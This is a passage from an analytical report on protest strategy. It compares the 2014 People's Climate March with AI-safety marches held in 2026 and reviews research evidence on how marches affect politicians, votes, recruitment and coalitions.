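350.org argued for a broad message on practical grounds. Phil Aroneanu, one of its organisers, said it was hard to show unity when the partners had such different approaches to climate change. Any specific demand would have driven some of them away. The supporters included the Climate Group, a non-profit whose funders included Duke Energy and Goldman Sachs, and System Change Not Climate Change, which is anti-capitalist. It is hard to imagine a policy both would have marched for. Aroneanu also thought that a huge crowd, whatever was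 on its placards, would prove wrong the politicians who kept telling campaigners that people did not care.

Critics objected that such a march made no demands of anyone. The Waging Nonviolence writer feared that political leaders could now claim to support the marchers without having to prove it. Two days after the march, President Obama told the United Nations, "Our citizens keep marching. We cannot pretend we do not hear them," a statement that committed him to no particular action. The journalist Chris Hedges had predicted that the march would be a "climate-themed street fair". Nastaran Mohit, a labour organiser, said in Truthout's *Confronting White Privilege in the Climate Justice Movement* that she was proud to have taken part but had doubts about the funding, the lack of demands and a route that went nowhere near the UN.

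Falzon and colleagues offer the best reply to the critics. They think the march was so large because it had no demands, and that the critics expected from it what other kinds of campaign do. A march like this can bring together people who might go on to build lasting relationships, organise a neighbourhood or fight for a law, but it cannot do those things itself.

The march kept its radicals partly because partners who wanted more could join another protest, Flood Wall Street, the next day. Climate Justice Alliance had put out the call that led to it. About 2,000 people sat down around the bronze bull near Wall Street, under a banner that equated capitalism with climate chaos, and the police eventually arrested 104 of them. One of the researchers belonged to a group in Boston whose members grew much keener on the whole weekend once they heard about Flood Wall Street.

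Nobody can test the claim that demands would have shrunk the crowd, but the March on Washington of 1963 had a list of demands and still drew about a quarter of a million people. Its organisers dealt with disagreement by stating in the programme that supporting the march did not necessarily mean endorsing every demand. The climate coalition could have done the same. Natalie McClellen, another organiser with System Change Not Climate Change, suggested demanding a percentage cut in emissions or a legally binding treaty. Either would have given Obama something to accept or refuse, so the case for making demands seems stronger than the case against.

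### How the partners competed for attention

A broad coalition also hopes that its members will meet and learn each other's arguments. Thorson and colleagues looked for signs of this in their collection of tweets from the three days around the march. They mapped which hashtags appeared in the same tweet, reasoning that someone who writes #peoplesclimate next to #fracking is linking the march to that cause. They also sorted 212 of the most frequently mentioned accounts by type and read everything four prominent accounts had posted.

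On the day of the march, the organisers' hashtag, #peoplesclimate, appeared alongside a quarter of all the other hashtags in the network, or roughly 750. The most-mentioned accounts belonged to a mix of activists, journalists, celebrities, officials and campaign groups.

However, the causes rarely connected. More than 95% of hashtag pairings occurred only once in the data. People attached their own concern to the main hashtag and did not pick up anyone else's. The researchers describe many individual messages competing for attention.

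The lead organisations did little to help. Only five of 350.org's 83 posts over the three days, and seven of Sierra Club's 98, shared what other people had written. The actor Mark Ruffalo posted only 40 times but shared eleven posts by others, and he answered a follower who asked what fracking was. UniteBlue, a network of American progressives, had posted nothing about climate the day before the march. It then used the occasion to promote its own hashtag, #ClimateOfDenial, which attacked conservative politicians and had almost caught up with the organisers' hashtag by 22 September. A few days later UniteBlue had stopped posting about climate.

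Hashtags are a crude measure of what people think, and this was one event on one platform. Marchers may have made connections in the street that they never posted about. Falzon and colleagues heard plenty of conversation during the hours-long wait on Central Park West, although they suspected that sorting the marchers into sections had kept some groups apart. Even so, a shared banner brought the partners to the same place but did not by itself get them to talk to each other. Somebody has to encourage those conversations, and in 2014 the organisations with the largest audiences mostly used their reach to advertise the march.

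### The London march of February 2026

PauseAI and Pull the Plug jointly held the first AI march of this kind in London at the end of February 2026. The marchers walked from OpenAI's offices past those of Meta and Google DeepMind, and finished with an assembly where they discussed their fears in small groups.

Transformer's reporter found that people had come for many different reasons. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its app store, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come because AI companies were copying their work. Fournes told the crowd that they disagreed about a lot but had all concluded that it was time to slow down, a demand about as specific as "climate action now".

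The terms of the partnership were tighter than those of 2014. Before the event, Miller wrote in *Joseph Miller's quick takes* that PauseAI UK had its own sign-up page and its own demands about slowing the development of the most advanced AI, and he had kept the two brands clearly distinct. He expected trouble from his own side because, in his experience, nearly everyone in AI safety likes the idea of a broad coalition until they meet partners who do not put extinction risk first.

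*One year of PauseAI UK* calls the march a great success in bringing together two historically opposed camps, and reports that they turned out in equal numbers. This is an organiser's opinion of its own event, but the equal turnout matters because neither group could treat the other as a junior partner.

By the autumn they were marching separately. PauseAI UK held a "March Against AI Extinction" on 21 November, and Pull the Plug marched two weeks later with Extinction Rebellion. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* let people choose a bloc, as the climate organisers had done in 2014. The choices were climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union, student and "other", so anyone worried about extinction would have had to tick "other". Neither group seems to have explained publicly why they marched separately, and each may simply have wanted its own event. Because they had separate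 demands and supporter lists, they could part without fighting over who owned them.

### Whom the AI groups should work with

PauseAI's international leadership is selective about allies. Da Rui and Fournes say they will not ally with anyone they expect to foster violence or use tactics that undermine their long-term aims. They are wary of groups that build on general anger at AI, because some of that anger verges on violence. They also want politicians to see PauseAI as mainstream. Parts of the industry are trying to portray opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign plants, and an ally could be labelled the same way. These concerns do not rule out a partner such as Pull the Plug, and da Rui and Fournes list the London march among PauseAI's achievements.

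Others think PauseAI is not choosy enough about its allies. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, objects that many PauseAI members are imitating the climate justice movement by trying to unite everyone who opposes work on AI.

One fear is drift, where the allies' concerns gradually replace the original one. PauseAI would face this risk even without allies. In the online discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. The group is in effect already a small coalition, and the faction focused on extinction writes its message. When data centres come up, the director tries to stick to the facts and bring the conversation back to extinction.

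Another fear is co-option. A commenter in the same discussion relayed the argument that amateurs who mobilise public anger will lose control of it to more skilled politicians. AI companies might, for example, set up a sham body to regulate themselves, win a seat on the panel that approves research, and then ban everyone's research except their own. PauseAI's answer is a precise demand, strict non-partisanship and members who have learned to expect such tricks. There is some evidence that members do expect them. When one volunteer proposed guidelines for ethical investment in AI companies, a colleague who had worked on climate spotted the risk of co-option within minutes and gave examples from corporate greenwashing.

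Avoiding angry allies offers limited protection against violence. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man over a petrol bomb attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he had written about the danger of extinction and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally. This is only one case, but he seems to have shared PauseAI's fears, so no rule about coalition partners would have kept him out.

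The opposite advice is to look for allies in unions, churches and town halls, and among people fighting data centres. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that people already hurt by AI will fight hardest, and that talk of extinction will not bring hundreds of people to a protest. John Sherman, who runs a group that warns the public about extinction, wants campaigners to "run full speed ahead" towards parents and opponents of data centres. Sherman is also an example of what worries the cautious side. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, dropped him soon after hiring him because he had once talked about burning down AI laboratories.

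Leicht objects that this would turn AI safety into an "omnicause", a bundle of everyone's complaints, and that legislators would drop the part about extinction when writing a law. Transformer counters with a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, in which every demographic group put extinction last among its concerns about AI. Extinction may therefore need to be combined with higher-ranked concerns to get into a bill at all.

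That poll predates September 2026, when warnings about extinction helped set off the rush to join PauseAI UK. According to the figures in Mills, the group's extinction march in November also drew a bigger crowd than Pull the Plug's march in December, which had a broader message. This is some evidence against McCoy's assumption that only everyday grievances can draw a large crowd, though it is weak because it rests on rough counts from two marches.

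Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, take a third position. *Keep the Coalition Large*, on the book's website, proposes working with anybody who wants to stop superintelligence, whatever they think about AI art, military drones or self-driving cars, as long as nobody bundles those issues with the main one. The model is the Cold War, when East and West set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow even though each saw the other as a terrible threat.

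This would combine a wide membership with a single narrow demand. The climate march also had a wide membership but made no specific demand. The weakness is that some partners may get nothing out of it. Washington and Moscow both already feared nuclear war, but a treaty on superintelligence does nothing for union members who fear for their jobs unless they also fear superintelligence.

### The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition

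Max Blair, an oboist in the Pittsburgh Symphony, has tried something like the third approach on a very small scale. In February 2026 he started the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, which asks local organisations to support federal legislation and an international treaty on the most advanced AI. He wrote in an opinion piece for PublicSource, a local news site, that the coalition is not anti-AI.

In his report on the first months, *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives*, he writes that the local League of Women Voters and the musicians' union joined early. Recruitment then slowed, and he is not sure why. As a symphony player, he could presumably get a hearing from the musicians' union more easily than from the steelworkers, so he may have run out of contacts.

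Blair had thought he would need at least fifteen member organisations before anyone took him seriously, but a congressional office agreed to see him when he had far fewer. The first staff member he met was already worried about extinction and had been pressing the congressman about it, but the congressman kept replying that he needed to see his constituents make it a top priority. Blair now sends the office regular news about AI. The work takes him two to six hours a week.

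The experiment has produced no law or public statement so far, but it does suggest that a short list of respectable local names is enough to get a meeting. A meeting falls far short of the pressure the congressman was asking for. For that, his office would need to hear from members of the League and the union, and it is unclear how many of them know that their organisation has joined.

### The data-centre votes

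On 3 November 2026 American voters showed the sort of pressure that the congressman wanted to see, but on another subject. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) gives CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states to restrict data centre construction. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026). Opponents of the data centres talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

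The results show that residents in dozens of places can gather support, put a precise question to their neighbours and win. They may not reflect national opinion, because measures like these reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. The local campaigns were also in touch with each other well before the vote. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* cited a finding by the monitoring group Data Center Watch that activism had escalated sharply in the second quarter of 2025 and that local activists were increasingly coordinating. No AI safety group has local campaigns comparable to these.

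AI companies need data centres, so a group worried about extinction could find thousands of organised allies among the people who oppose building them. But the two sides want different things, and a company can divide them by offering to pay for its own power supply and recycle its cooling water. Residents who were worried about bills and wells would then have what they wanted and could stop campaigning, while the company trained the same model in the same building. If the town refuses anyway, the company can build in the next county.

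The interests overlap much more at national level. A national limit on large new AI data centres would spare the towns and slow the growth of computing power, which is what the extinction campaigners care about. Leicht would answer that a moratorium on data centres would rally supporters but make a poor law. PauseAI might hesitate too, since its proposed treaty would send inspectors to data centres but not require any to close.

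The extinction groups should probably march with the data-centre campaigners on terms like those of the London march: separate demands, separate lists of supporters, and prior agreement on what either side may say on behalf of both. They should not adopt the arguments about water and bills as their own, because some of them doubt those arguments and their partners would soon notice. They should also tell the residents at the start that a better deal on electricity would not satisfy the extinction groups. Otherwise the residents will find out when the company makes its offer.

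## What a march can achieve, and the AI marches so far

A march can show politicians how much support a cause has, change public opinion, recruit members, and strengthen ties between the organisations that plan it. A march that does one of these well may fail at the others. For example, it may impress a minister even though the organisers collected no contact details from the marchers. Researchers have measured the effect of protests on votes with some care, but have hardly measured their effect on organisations.

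### The signal to politicians

Politicians can't easily tell how many voters care enough about an issue to act on it. Polls don't help much, because answering one takes little effort. Somebody who gives up a Saturday and pays for a coach ticket to march probably cares more, and may also vote, donate or knock on doors over the same issue.

*Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017) tested how Belgian national and regional politicians respond to television news items about a demonstration. The items varied in how many protesters there seemed to be, how far they agreed with each other, how respectable they looked and how committed they were. Size and agreement most affected how important the politicians thought the issue was, what position they took and what they said they would do. The experiment measured intentions straight after a short clip, so it can't show whether the politicians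 later voted differently.

Coalitions face a trade-off, because a broad message brings in more people but they agree about less. The organisers of the People's Climate March prioritised size over agreement, as did PauseAI and Pull the Plug when they held their London march in February 2026.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that the size of a protest has become a weaker sign of a movement's capacity. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington had to arrange everything by telephone, post and personal contact, including tens of thousands of packed lunches. A politician who saw that crowd could infer that its organisers also had the skill and discipline for other work, such as registering voters. Social media now allow a group to fill a square in days without acquiring those skills. Such a movement may also be unable to change its tactics, because nobody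 in it has the authority to negotiate or decide what to do next.

For example, suppose a senator thinks there is a 20% chance that a movement is strong enough to affect her re-election. Strong movements manage a march of 100,000 people 80% of the time, and weak ones 10% of the time. If she sees such a march, she should raise her estimate to 67%. Now suppose that social media let weak movements manage one 40% of the time. A march of the same size would then be weaker evidence of a strong movement, and should raise her estimate to only 33%.

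On this argument, the 2014 climate march should have counted for more than most crowds of its size, because it took eight months and over a thousand organisations to put together. But politicians watching on television see only the crowd, so organisers who want credit for the work behind it have to show that work in another way, such as by having each union and church that took part send a delegation to its local elected representative the following month.

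The Women's March of January 2017 is a difficult case for Tufekci's argument. It began with Facebook posts just after the presidential election and drew several million people across the United States about ten weeks later. Many of them went on to join local groups that campaigned in the 2018 congressional elections. Apparently a crowd that gathers quickly can still organise afterwards, though it's hard to tell on the day whether it will.

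### The 3.5% figure

Campaigners often say that a movement wins once 3.5% of the population takes part. The figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who compiled data with Maria Stephan on 323 violent and non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 for their book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). Chenoweth later noticed that every campaign in the data that had at least 3.5% of the population taking part at its peak had succeeded.

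The campaigns in that data were trying to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. A campaign for a treaty or a carbon tax instead needs the existing government's cooperation for years. Few campaigns ever reached 3.5%, and most successful campaigns had fewer people, so the figure isn't a minimum. Reaching it doesn't guarantee success either. In a 2020 paper of "cautionary updates" on the rule, Chenoweth identified two campaigns that passed the threshold and failed, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain from 2011.

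It is also unclear whether turnout itself causes a movement to win. A movement that can get 3.5% of a country into the street usually has the sympathy of many more people, including some in the army and the civil service. If bringing down a government depends on those sympathisers, a campaign that recruited 3.5% and had no other support would fail.

Even as a rough guide, the number is far above anything in this report. It would mean about 12 million people in the United States or 2.4 million in Britain. The organisers' first count for the 2014 march, 310,000, was about 0.1% of the American population.

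### Changing opinions and votes

A march can change minds through press coverage and through conversations in which marchers tell relatives and colleagues why they went. This effect is hard to measure because protests tend to be largest where people already support the cause. If a city with big climate marches votes for green candidates, it might have done so without the marches.

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rain to get around this. The conservative Tea Party movement held rallies in hundreds of places on 15 April 2009, the day American tax returns are due. The paper compared counties that had a similar chance of rain that day, some of which got rain and some of which stayed dry. Rain cut attendance by about half. Since it fell more or less at random, later political differences between the wet and dry counties were probably due to the size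 of the rallies.

The dry counties later had more Tea Party activists, more conservative opinions and more Republican votes in the 2010 congressional elections. Their representatives also voted more conservatively in Congress. The estimates imply that each additional protester produced between seven and fourteen additional Republican votes. The protesters could not have cast that many votes themselves, so the rallies must have influenced people who stayed at home.

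The method has a weakness because rain can affect politics in other ways. Jonathan Mellon's *Rain, Rain, Go Away* lists nearly 200 other variables that researchers have linked to the weather. Madestam and colleagues partly answered this objection by checking their results against rain on other dates.

The study is also better evidence about local rallies than about national marches, because it compared hundreds of places with each other and the effects it found were near the rallies. A march that takes 50 people out of Pittsburgh for the day might do less for opinion in Pittsburgh than the same 50 people standing outside its city hall. If so, the sister marches of 2014 and 2017 may have changed more votes per participant than the main events.

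The best comparable evidence on climate comes from Germany. *The Power of Youth* (Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues, 2022) used mobile phone data to estimate how many people from each area attended nearly 4,000 climate protests in 2019. The Green Party won more votes in areas with stronger participation in Fridays for Future, both in elections that year and afterwards, and the effect remained after several attempts to correct for places that were already greener. Many of the strikers were too young to vote, but the researchers found signs that children had persuaded their parents, that local newspapers had covered the environment more, and that Green politicians had posted more about climate.

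A second German study, Brehm and Gruhl (2024), measured opinions directly, using a long-running survey that some people happened to answer just before a climate protest and others just after. Among about 24,500 respondents, concern about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher after a protest. The effect is small, but a single protest can hardly be expected to do more.

Germany had an established Green Party and proportional representation, so a voter whose child had persuaded her to worry about the climate could obviously respond by voting Green. Tea Party supporters could vote Republican. Voters who come to fear AI have no comparable party in Britain or the United States, so the same change of opinion would probably produce fewer votes. But opinion on AI may be less settled than opinion on tax was in 2009, which could help AI groups.

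### Recruiting members

A march brings together people who care enough to turn up, which makes it a good place to recruit. But the organisers have to collect names and then offer people something to do. In the Tea Party study, the counties where it didn't rain on the day of the first rally later had more activists, which suggests that a larger first rally can lead to a larger local movement.

Daniel Hunter, an American organiser and trainer, describes the opposite result in his *Climate Resistance Handbook*, quoted in *Building the climate movement we need* (Carlyle, 2019). His group wanted to stop the American war in Iraq, and its first march in his city drew 2,000 people and good press coverage. The second drew 10,000, the largest march he had ever helped to organise. The third drew 1,500 and less coverage, and the fourth drew only a few hundred people and almost no journalists. Hunter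 concludes that the group had needed a plan but "just had a tactic".

Ten thousand people came to the second march, which would have looked like proof that the approach was working. But the group apparently gave most of them nothing to do except march again. Repetition may not be the only reason turnout fell. If the later marches took place after the invasion had begun, people could reasonably have stayed at home because they could no longer prevent it.

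Carlyle contrasts the story with Earth Quaker Action Team, a small Philadelphia group that wanted the bank PNC to stop financing companies that blow the tops off mountains to mine coal. The group began with a handful of people outside a flower show in March 2010, and by December 2014 it could hold 30 actions in 12 states and Washington, D.C., on the same day. Its members occupied bank branches, fasted, interrupted shareholder meetings and persuaded customers to move $3.6 million out of their accounts. PNC gave way in March 2015, though coal companies were in financial trouble by then, so the bank may have had other reasons too. Unlike Hunter's group, which kept using the same tactic, Earth Quaker Action Team changed tactics constantly while keeping one target and one demand for five years.

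Some AI organisers are already treating marchers as possible volunteers. On the form for its December march, Pull The Plug asked people for their postcode and invited them to help with planning, outreach, art, fundraising or tech, or to run an event at a university. Phoning the people who offered to help matters more than the form itself, and keeping them involved for years is even harder.

### Binding organisations together

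Organisations that plan a march together have to meet, share money and keep promises to a deadline, which may make it easier for them to work together next time. This is plausible, but most of the evidence is testimony from people who were involved. To test this, researchers would need to compare coalitions that marched with similar ones that didn't, and such pairs are hard to find.

The 2014 march offers some support, since its coalition survived to organise another in 2017. At the union rally before the 2014 march, the head of the Sierra Club reminded the crowd that unions had helped to pay for the first Earth Day in 1970, according to The Nation's *The People's Climate March Was Huge, but Will It Change Everything?*. But Chris Erikson, who led the New York electricians' local, told the magazine that nobody could close coal mines without knowing where the replacement jobs would come from.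 Unions and environmental groups had marched together without settling their main disagreement. The groups that marched together in London in February 2026 were marching separately by the autumn, so a shared march doesn't guarantee a lasting alliance.

### What the 2014 march changed

Supporters credit the People's Climate March with helping to bring about the Paris Agreement of December 2015, but governments had already agreed in 2011 to conclude a new climate deal by 2015. The United States and China announced a joint plan on emissions in November 2014, seven weeks after the march, but they had been negotiating for months. The march may have made leaders more willing to commit, but there is no good way to tell.

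The announcements made around the same weekend have a similar problem. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, whose money originally came from Standard Oil, said the day after the march that it would sell its fossil fuel investments, alongside other institutions. The Nation knew about this in advance, so the decision must have come before the march. New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, committed the city on the day of the march to an 80% cut in emissions by 2050, and his staff must also have prepared that plan beforehand. But both wanted the attention the march brought, and a public promise is harder to drop than a private one. The march probably affected the timing and publicity of these decisions more than their content.

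Gallup's annual poll shows no jump in public concern after the march. In March 2014, 34% of Americans worried "a great deal" about global warming, and a year later 32% did. The march could have had a brief effect that faded by spring, or a local one that a national poll would miss.

The clearest effects are on the people and groups that took part. Tens of thousands of marchers had not protested for at least five years. The coalition continued, and used the experience it had gained in its work in Washington. Organisers and politicians at the march claimed that it built "power" or woke up the world, but nobody has confirmed these claims since. The march may well have had effects too diffuse to measure, but an AI group deciding whether to spend a year's money on something similar should count on the recruits and working relationships, and treat a change in government policy as a bonus.

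### The AI marches of 2026

PauseAI's British protests started very small. Foot reports that only two people attended the first, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. They were Alistair Stewart, who had organised it, and Joseph Miller. Jones reports in *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI* that about 20 people stood in Parliament Square in February 2025. *One year of PauseAI UK* says that the branch's largest protest around that time had drawn fewer than 50.

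The joint march of 28 February 2026 was much larger. PauseAI (2026) put attendance at more than 300 and called the march the largest protest ever to focus on AI. Transformer's reporter also estimated about 300 at the peak. Pull the Plug's figure of 500 covered the whole day, including people who came only for the discussion afterwards. The marchers demanded that the heads of the leading AI companies publicly support a pause. PauseAI's press release noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already done so in principle. This let the marchers ask the others why they hadn't.

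The reporter had expected everyone there to be talking about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had been in the news all week, but the people they asked hadn't been following it. This is encouraging for a movement that began among AI researchers, because politicians have less reason to dismiss a crowd that isn't made up of specialists.

PauseAI UK's next big march, on 21 November, went from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reported about a thousand people, most of them young, and Mills gave a similar number. The news agency Anadolu reported only "hundreds" in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, so a thousand is probably an upper estimate.

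American protests have been less regular. Intelligibberish's *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026) previewed a march on three companies in San Francisco on 21 March, but the turnout is unconfirmed. Hunter's *Photos* (2026), published by the local news site Mission Local, reported that hundreds of people walked from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in July. Only about two dozen people came to each of the city's rallies in September and October.

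| Date in 2026 | Place | Organiser | Demand | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | Company heads should publicly back a pause | About 300 at the peak (Transformer); 500 over the day, by Pull the Plug's count |
| 21 March | San Francisco | Unconfirmed | A pause in AI development | Unconfirmed; Intelligibberish announced it beforehand |
| July | San Francisco | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; marchers visited three AI companies | Hundreds (Hunter's photo report) |
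| 15 September | London, Downing Street | PauseAI UK | Government should stop firms developing the next generation of AI | No count (Foot) |
| 17 September | San Francisco, Dreamforce conference | Stop the AI Race | An end to the race between companies | About two dozen (Torrez) |
| 20 October | San Francisco, as part of a walkout in 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | A freeze on AI development and new federal rules | About two dozen in San Francisco; no national total (KQED) |
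| Mid-November | San Francisco, Anthropic | Unconfirmed | A ban on recursive self-improvement | More than 100 (IBTimes UK) |
| 21 November | London | PauseAI UK | A moratorium on the most advanced systems | About 1,000 (Mills); "hundreds" (Anadolu) |
| 5 December | London | Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion | State controls on AI and on the growth of data centres | Hundreds (Mills) |

The London marches and the San Francisco rallies are not really comparable. All three London marches were on Saturdays, while the two small San Francisco rallies were on a Thursday morning and a Tuesday, when people with jobs can't easily attend. The October walkout also had many other sites. Two dozen people at each of 50 sites would make 1,200, about as many as PauseAI's November march, though this is only a guess at the scale because San Francisco may not have been typical. If the Tea Party findings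 carry over, those 50 small rallies could have influenced local opinion as much as one march of the same total size.

All of these events were far smaller than the People's Climate March of 2014. The lowest serious estimate for that march, 125,000 people, is 125 times the highest estimate for any AI march in the table. London held a sister march in 2014 that drew 30,000 people, its organisers told The Nation, which is 30 times PauseAI's largest turnout. Even the average sister event that year, with roughly 110 people, was several times the size of the Dreamforce rally.

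PauseAI UK is growing quickly, though. It grew from 300 in February to 1,000 in November, doubling about every five months. At that rate, it would match the low estimate for New York in late 2029, after seven more doublings over nearly three years. Two data points are a poor basis for a forecast, and the second came just after an exceptional burst of publicity.

That publicity also shows how few supporters march. Even if September's rush brought PauseAI UK only 20,000 sign-ups and all of the thousand marchers in November were among them, only one in 20 of the new supporters came. Most presumably live outside London, and giving up a Saturday in November takes much more commitment than filling in a form.

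PauseAI UK has also changed targets, protesting to one company, Parliament, several companies at once and the prime minister. None of them has faced the sustained pressure that PNC did. The basic demand has remained a pause, so the protests are not the aimless repetition that Daniel Hunter describes. A second march to Downing Street would be more useful if supporters had spent the months before it visiting their own MPs.

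### Whether large protests must grow from small ones

AI campaigners disagree about the value of 20-person protests. Some organisers think large protests can only grow out of small ones. Small protests train stewards and speakers, attract the first volunteers and show that the group exists. Miller told Transformer that the previous summer's tiny protest had led to the February march, and predicted that the march would look tiny compared with what came next.

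The sceptics say big protests usually start big. A wave of news and online discussion brings out a large crowd, which grows for a few weeks and then shrinks. They think years of small protests play little part, and that a group that hasn't grown for many months probably won't. They add that small protests might even do some harm, by getting journalists and the public used to the idea that hardly anyone cares.

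The sceptics' examples include the campaigns against American internet piracy bills in 2012 and against a new railway station in Stuttgart. The Stuttgart case doesn't fit well, because the weekly demonstrations there began with four people in October 2009 and drew tens of thousands within a year. The region also had decades of experience of environmental protest. Greta Thunberg began her school strike alone in August 2018, and more than a million people joined the global strike of March 2019. Both movements grew in months rather than years, which supports part of the sceptics' view.

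Germany's anti-nuclear movement suggests a better account. On 12 March 2011, the day after an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, about 60,000 people formed a human chain between Stuttgart and a nearby reactor. Campaigners had planned the event before the accident. Two weeks later, much larger crowds marched in four German cities, and the government soon decided to close the country's reactors. People in other countries with nuclear power saw the same news, but protests there were far smaller. The accident alarmed people, and Germany already had organisations ready to give them a time and place to protest.

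PauseAI UK had something like this experience on a small scale. It grew from two people to perhaps 50 in two years, which under the sceptics' rule was a reason to give up. When the warnings of September 2026 reached the newspapers, the branch had a website, a spokesman and a protest at Downing Street within days, and it held its largest march two months later. Small protests were one way to prepare, but a group could presumably have prepared just as well without them, by training volunteers and building alliances.

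So the sceptics are probably right that small protests are not necessary, and the organisers are right that somebody has to do the preparation. Turnout is therefore a poor measure of a quiet protest's value. A better measure is how many of the participants could run a march of 5,000 at a month's notice.

### The pledge to march on Washington

Yudkowsky and Soares have tried to skip small marches and start with a large one. On the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, people can pledge to march in Washington for a treaty against superintelligence if 100,000 people make the same pledge. No such march had taken place by early December 2026, so the pledges had presumably not reached 100,000, though it is unclear how far short they were.

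The pledge addresses a coordination problem. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have. One needs nobody else, the next needs one other person, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 are rioting. But if the second person needs two others instead of one, the first person riots alone, even though the crowd's feelings are almost the same.

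A march has the same difficulty. There may be 100,000 Americans who would go to Washington if they expected a huge crowd, but who stay at home because each expects only 200 people to come. A conditional pledge lets them find out at no risk how many others would go. It also spares the organisers the cost and humiliation of a march that almost nobody attends, and gives them a list of names whether or not the march happens.

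But signing a pledge takes much less effort than marching, so on Tufekci's argument it is a much weaker signal. Crowdfunding sites that use the same all-or-nothing rule take people's card details and charge them if the project reaches its target, but march organisers can't make signers turn up. If half the signers came, 100,000 pledges would produce 50,000 marchers, about what organisers claimed for the 2013 climate rally. If they came at the rate of PauseAI UK's new supporters, 5,000 would march.

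The pledge also lacks the fixed date that Cagan thought a march needed. Without one, nobody can book a coach, apply for a permit or ask a union to cancel its Saturday meeting. Once the count reached 100,000, the organisers would still need a few months to prepare, and some early signers would have changed their minds or stopped using the email address they gave.

The pledge could also embarrass the campaign. If the counter sticks at a fraction of its target, opponents can quote the number, and supporters may conclude that they are more alone than they had thought. The high threshold makes this worse. Twenty thousand people in Washington would be by far the largest AI protest in the world, but under the terms of the pledge, 20,000 signatures would count as a failure and the march would not take place.

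Several lower thresholds would avoid most of this. A thousand pledges in one state could trigger a rally at its capitol, and 20,000 nationwide could trigger a smaller march in Washington on a significant date, such as the opening of treaty talks. Organisations could also pledge to fill a number of coaches, which is closer to how the climate coalition reached its target of 100,000. Organisers would learn from each step how many signers actually come, before they hired equipment such as video screens.

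## Distributed organising: how 350.org worked with few staff

While the march pledge asks people to travel to Washington, 350.org's early campaigns asked people to take action where they were, all on the same day. This approach is called distributed organising. Volunteers start and run local groups or events, and a small central team supplies the date, theme, tools and training. *Climate Activism at Glasgow* (Hall, 2021) adds that the volunteers choose their own targets and arguments, and that an online platform connects their work.

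350.org adopted distributed organising out of necessity. Jon Warnow, its digital director, told Liacas, for *The 350.org and Hollaback! approach to distributed campaigning*, that such a small staff could never have run a "command and control" programme.

### Email lists, chapters and leaderless networks

An organisation with a big email list can look similar from outside because it also has few staff and many supporters. But its staff choose the issue and write the request, and the supporters sign, donate or forward it. *Transnational Advocacy in the Digital Era* (Hall, 2022) describes how such organisations use data to find the issue of the day and drop campaigns that attract less support. Their supporters never need to meet, and most would have no way of contacting each other if the organisation closed.

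A chapter system gives local members more power than 350.org did. Sierra Club members elect their local chapter's officers and vote for the national board, so they can change what the whole organisation does, though this takes a lot of meetings. A 350.org volunteer could start a group without winning an election, but nobody could vote her out, and she had no vote on 350.org's strategy.

In a leaderless network, nobody sets the strategy. Occupy Wall Street spread from New York to 951 cities in 2011 without a central office. Liacas cites Todd Wolfson, a scholar and former activist, who thinks such movements faded quickly because their local groups had too much autonomy.

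Karpf's view, according to the Social Science Research Council's summary of his book *The MoveOn Effect*, is that people were organising through different organisations. Some writers on the internet argued instead that people no longer needed organisations, since anyone could now start a petition or find allies alone, an idea Karpf (2014) describes in *Disruptive Hybridity* as "organizing without organizations". 350.org fits Karpf's description well, because its staff worked very hard to make thousands of events look spontaneous.

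### The rehearsal in 2007

McKibben and a handful of students had already tried the method in the United States. Their campaign, Step It Up, worked from an office in New Hampshire and ran almost entirely through a website. It inspired about 1,400 events on its first day of action, in April 2007, and 481 on its second, in November, at least one of them in every state. The drop was an early sign that people who organise one event will not necessarily organise another.

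Dana Fisher studied ten of the November events for *Who Are Climate Change Activists in America?* (Fisher, 2008). The smallest drew 12 people and the largest 250. Five had 50 or fewer, and 600 of the 842 people in total were at the three largest. She left out concerts and art events, so these ten may not be typical.

The people who came were already active. In the previous year, 99% had signed a petition and 89% had contacted an elected official, and 95% placed themselves left of centre. This was partly deliberate. *Preaching to the choir* (Hestres, 2014), which drew on interviews with staff at two climate campaigns, found that the campaigns concentrated on mobilising people who already agreed with them.

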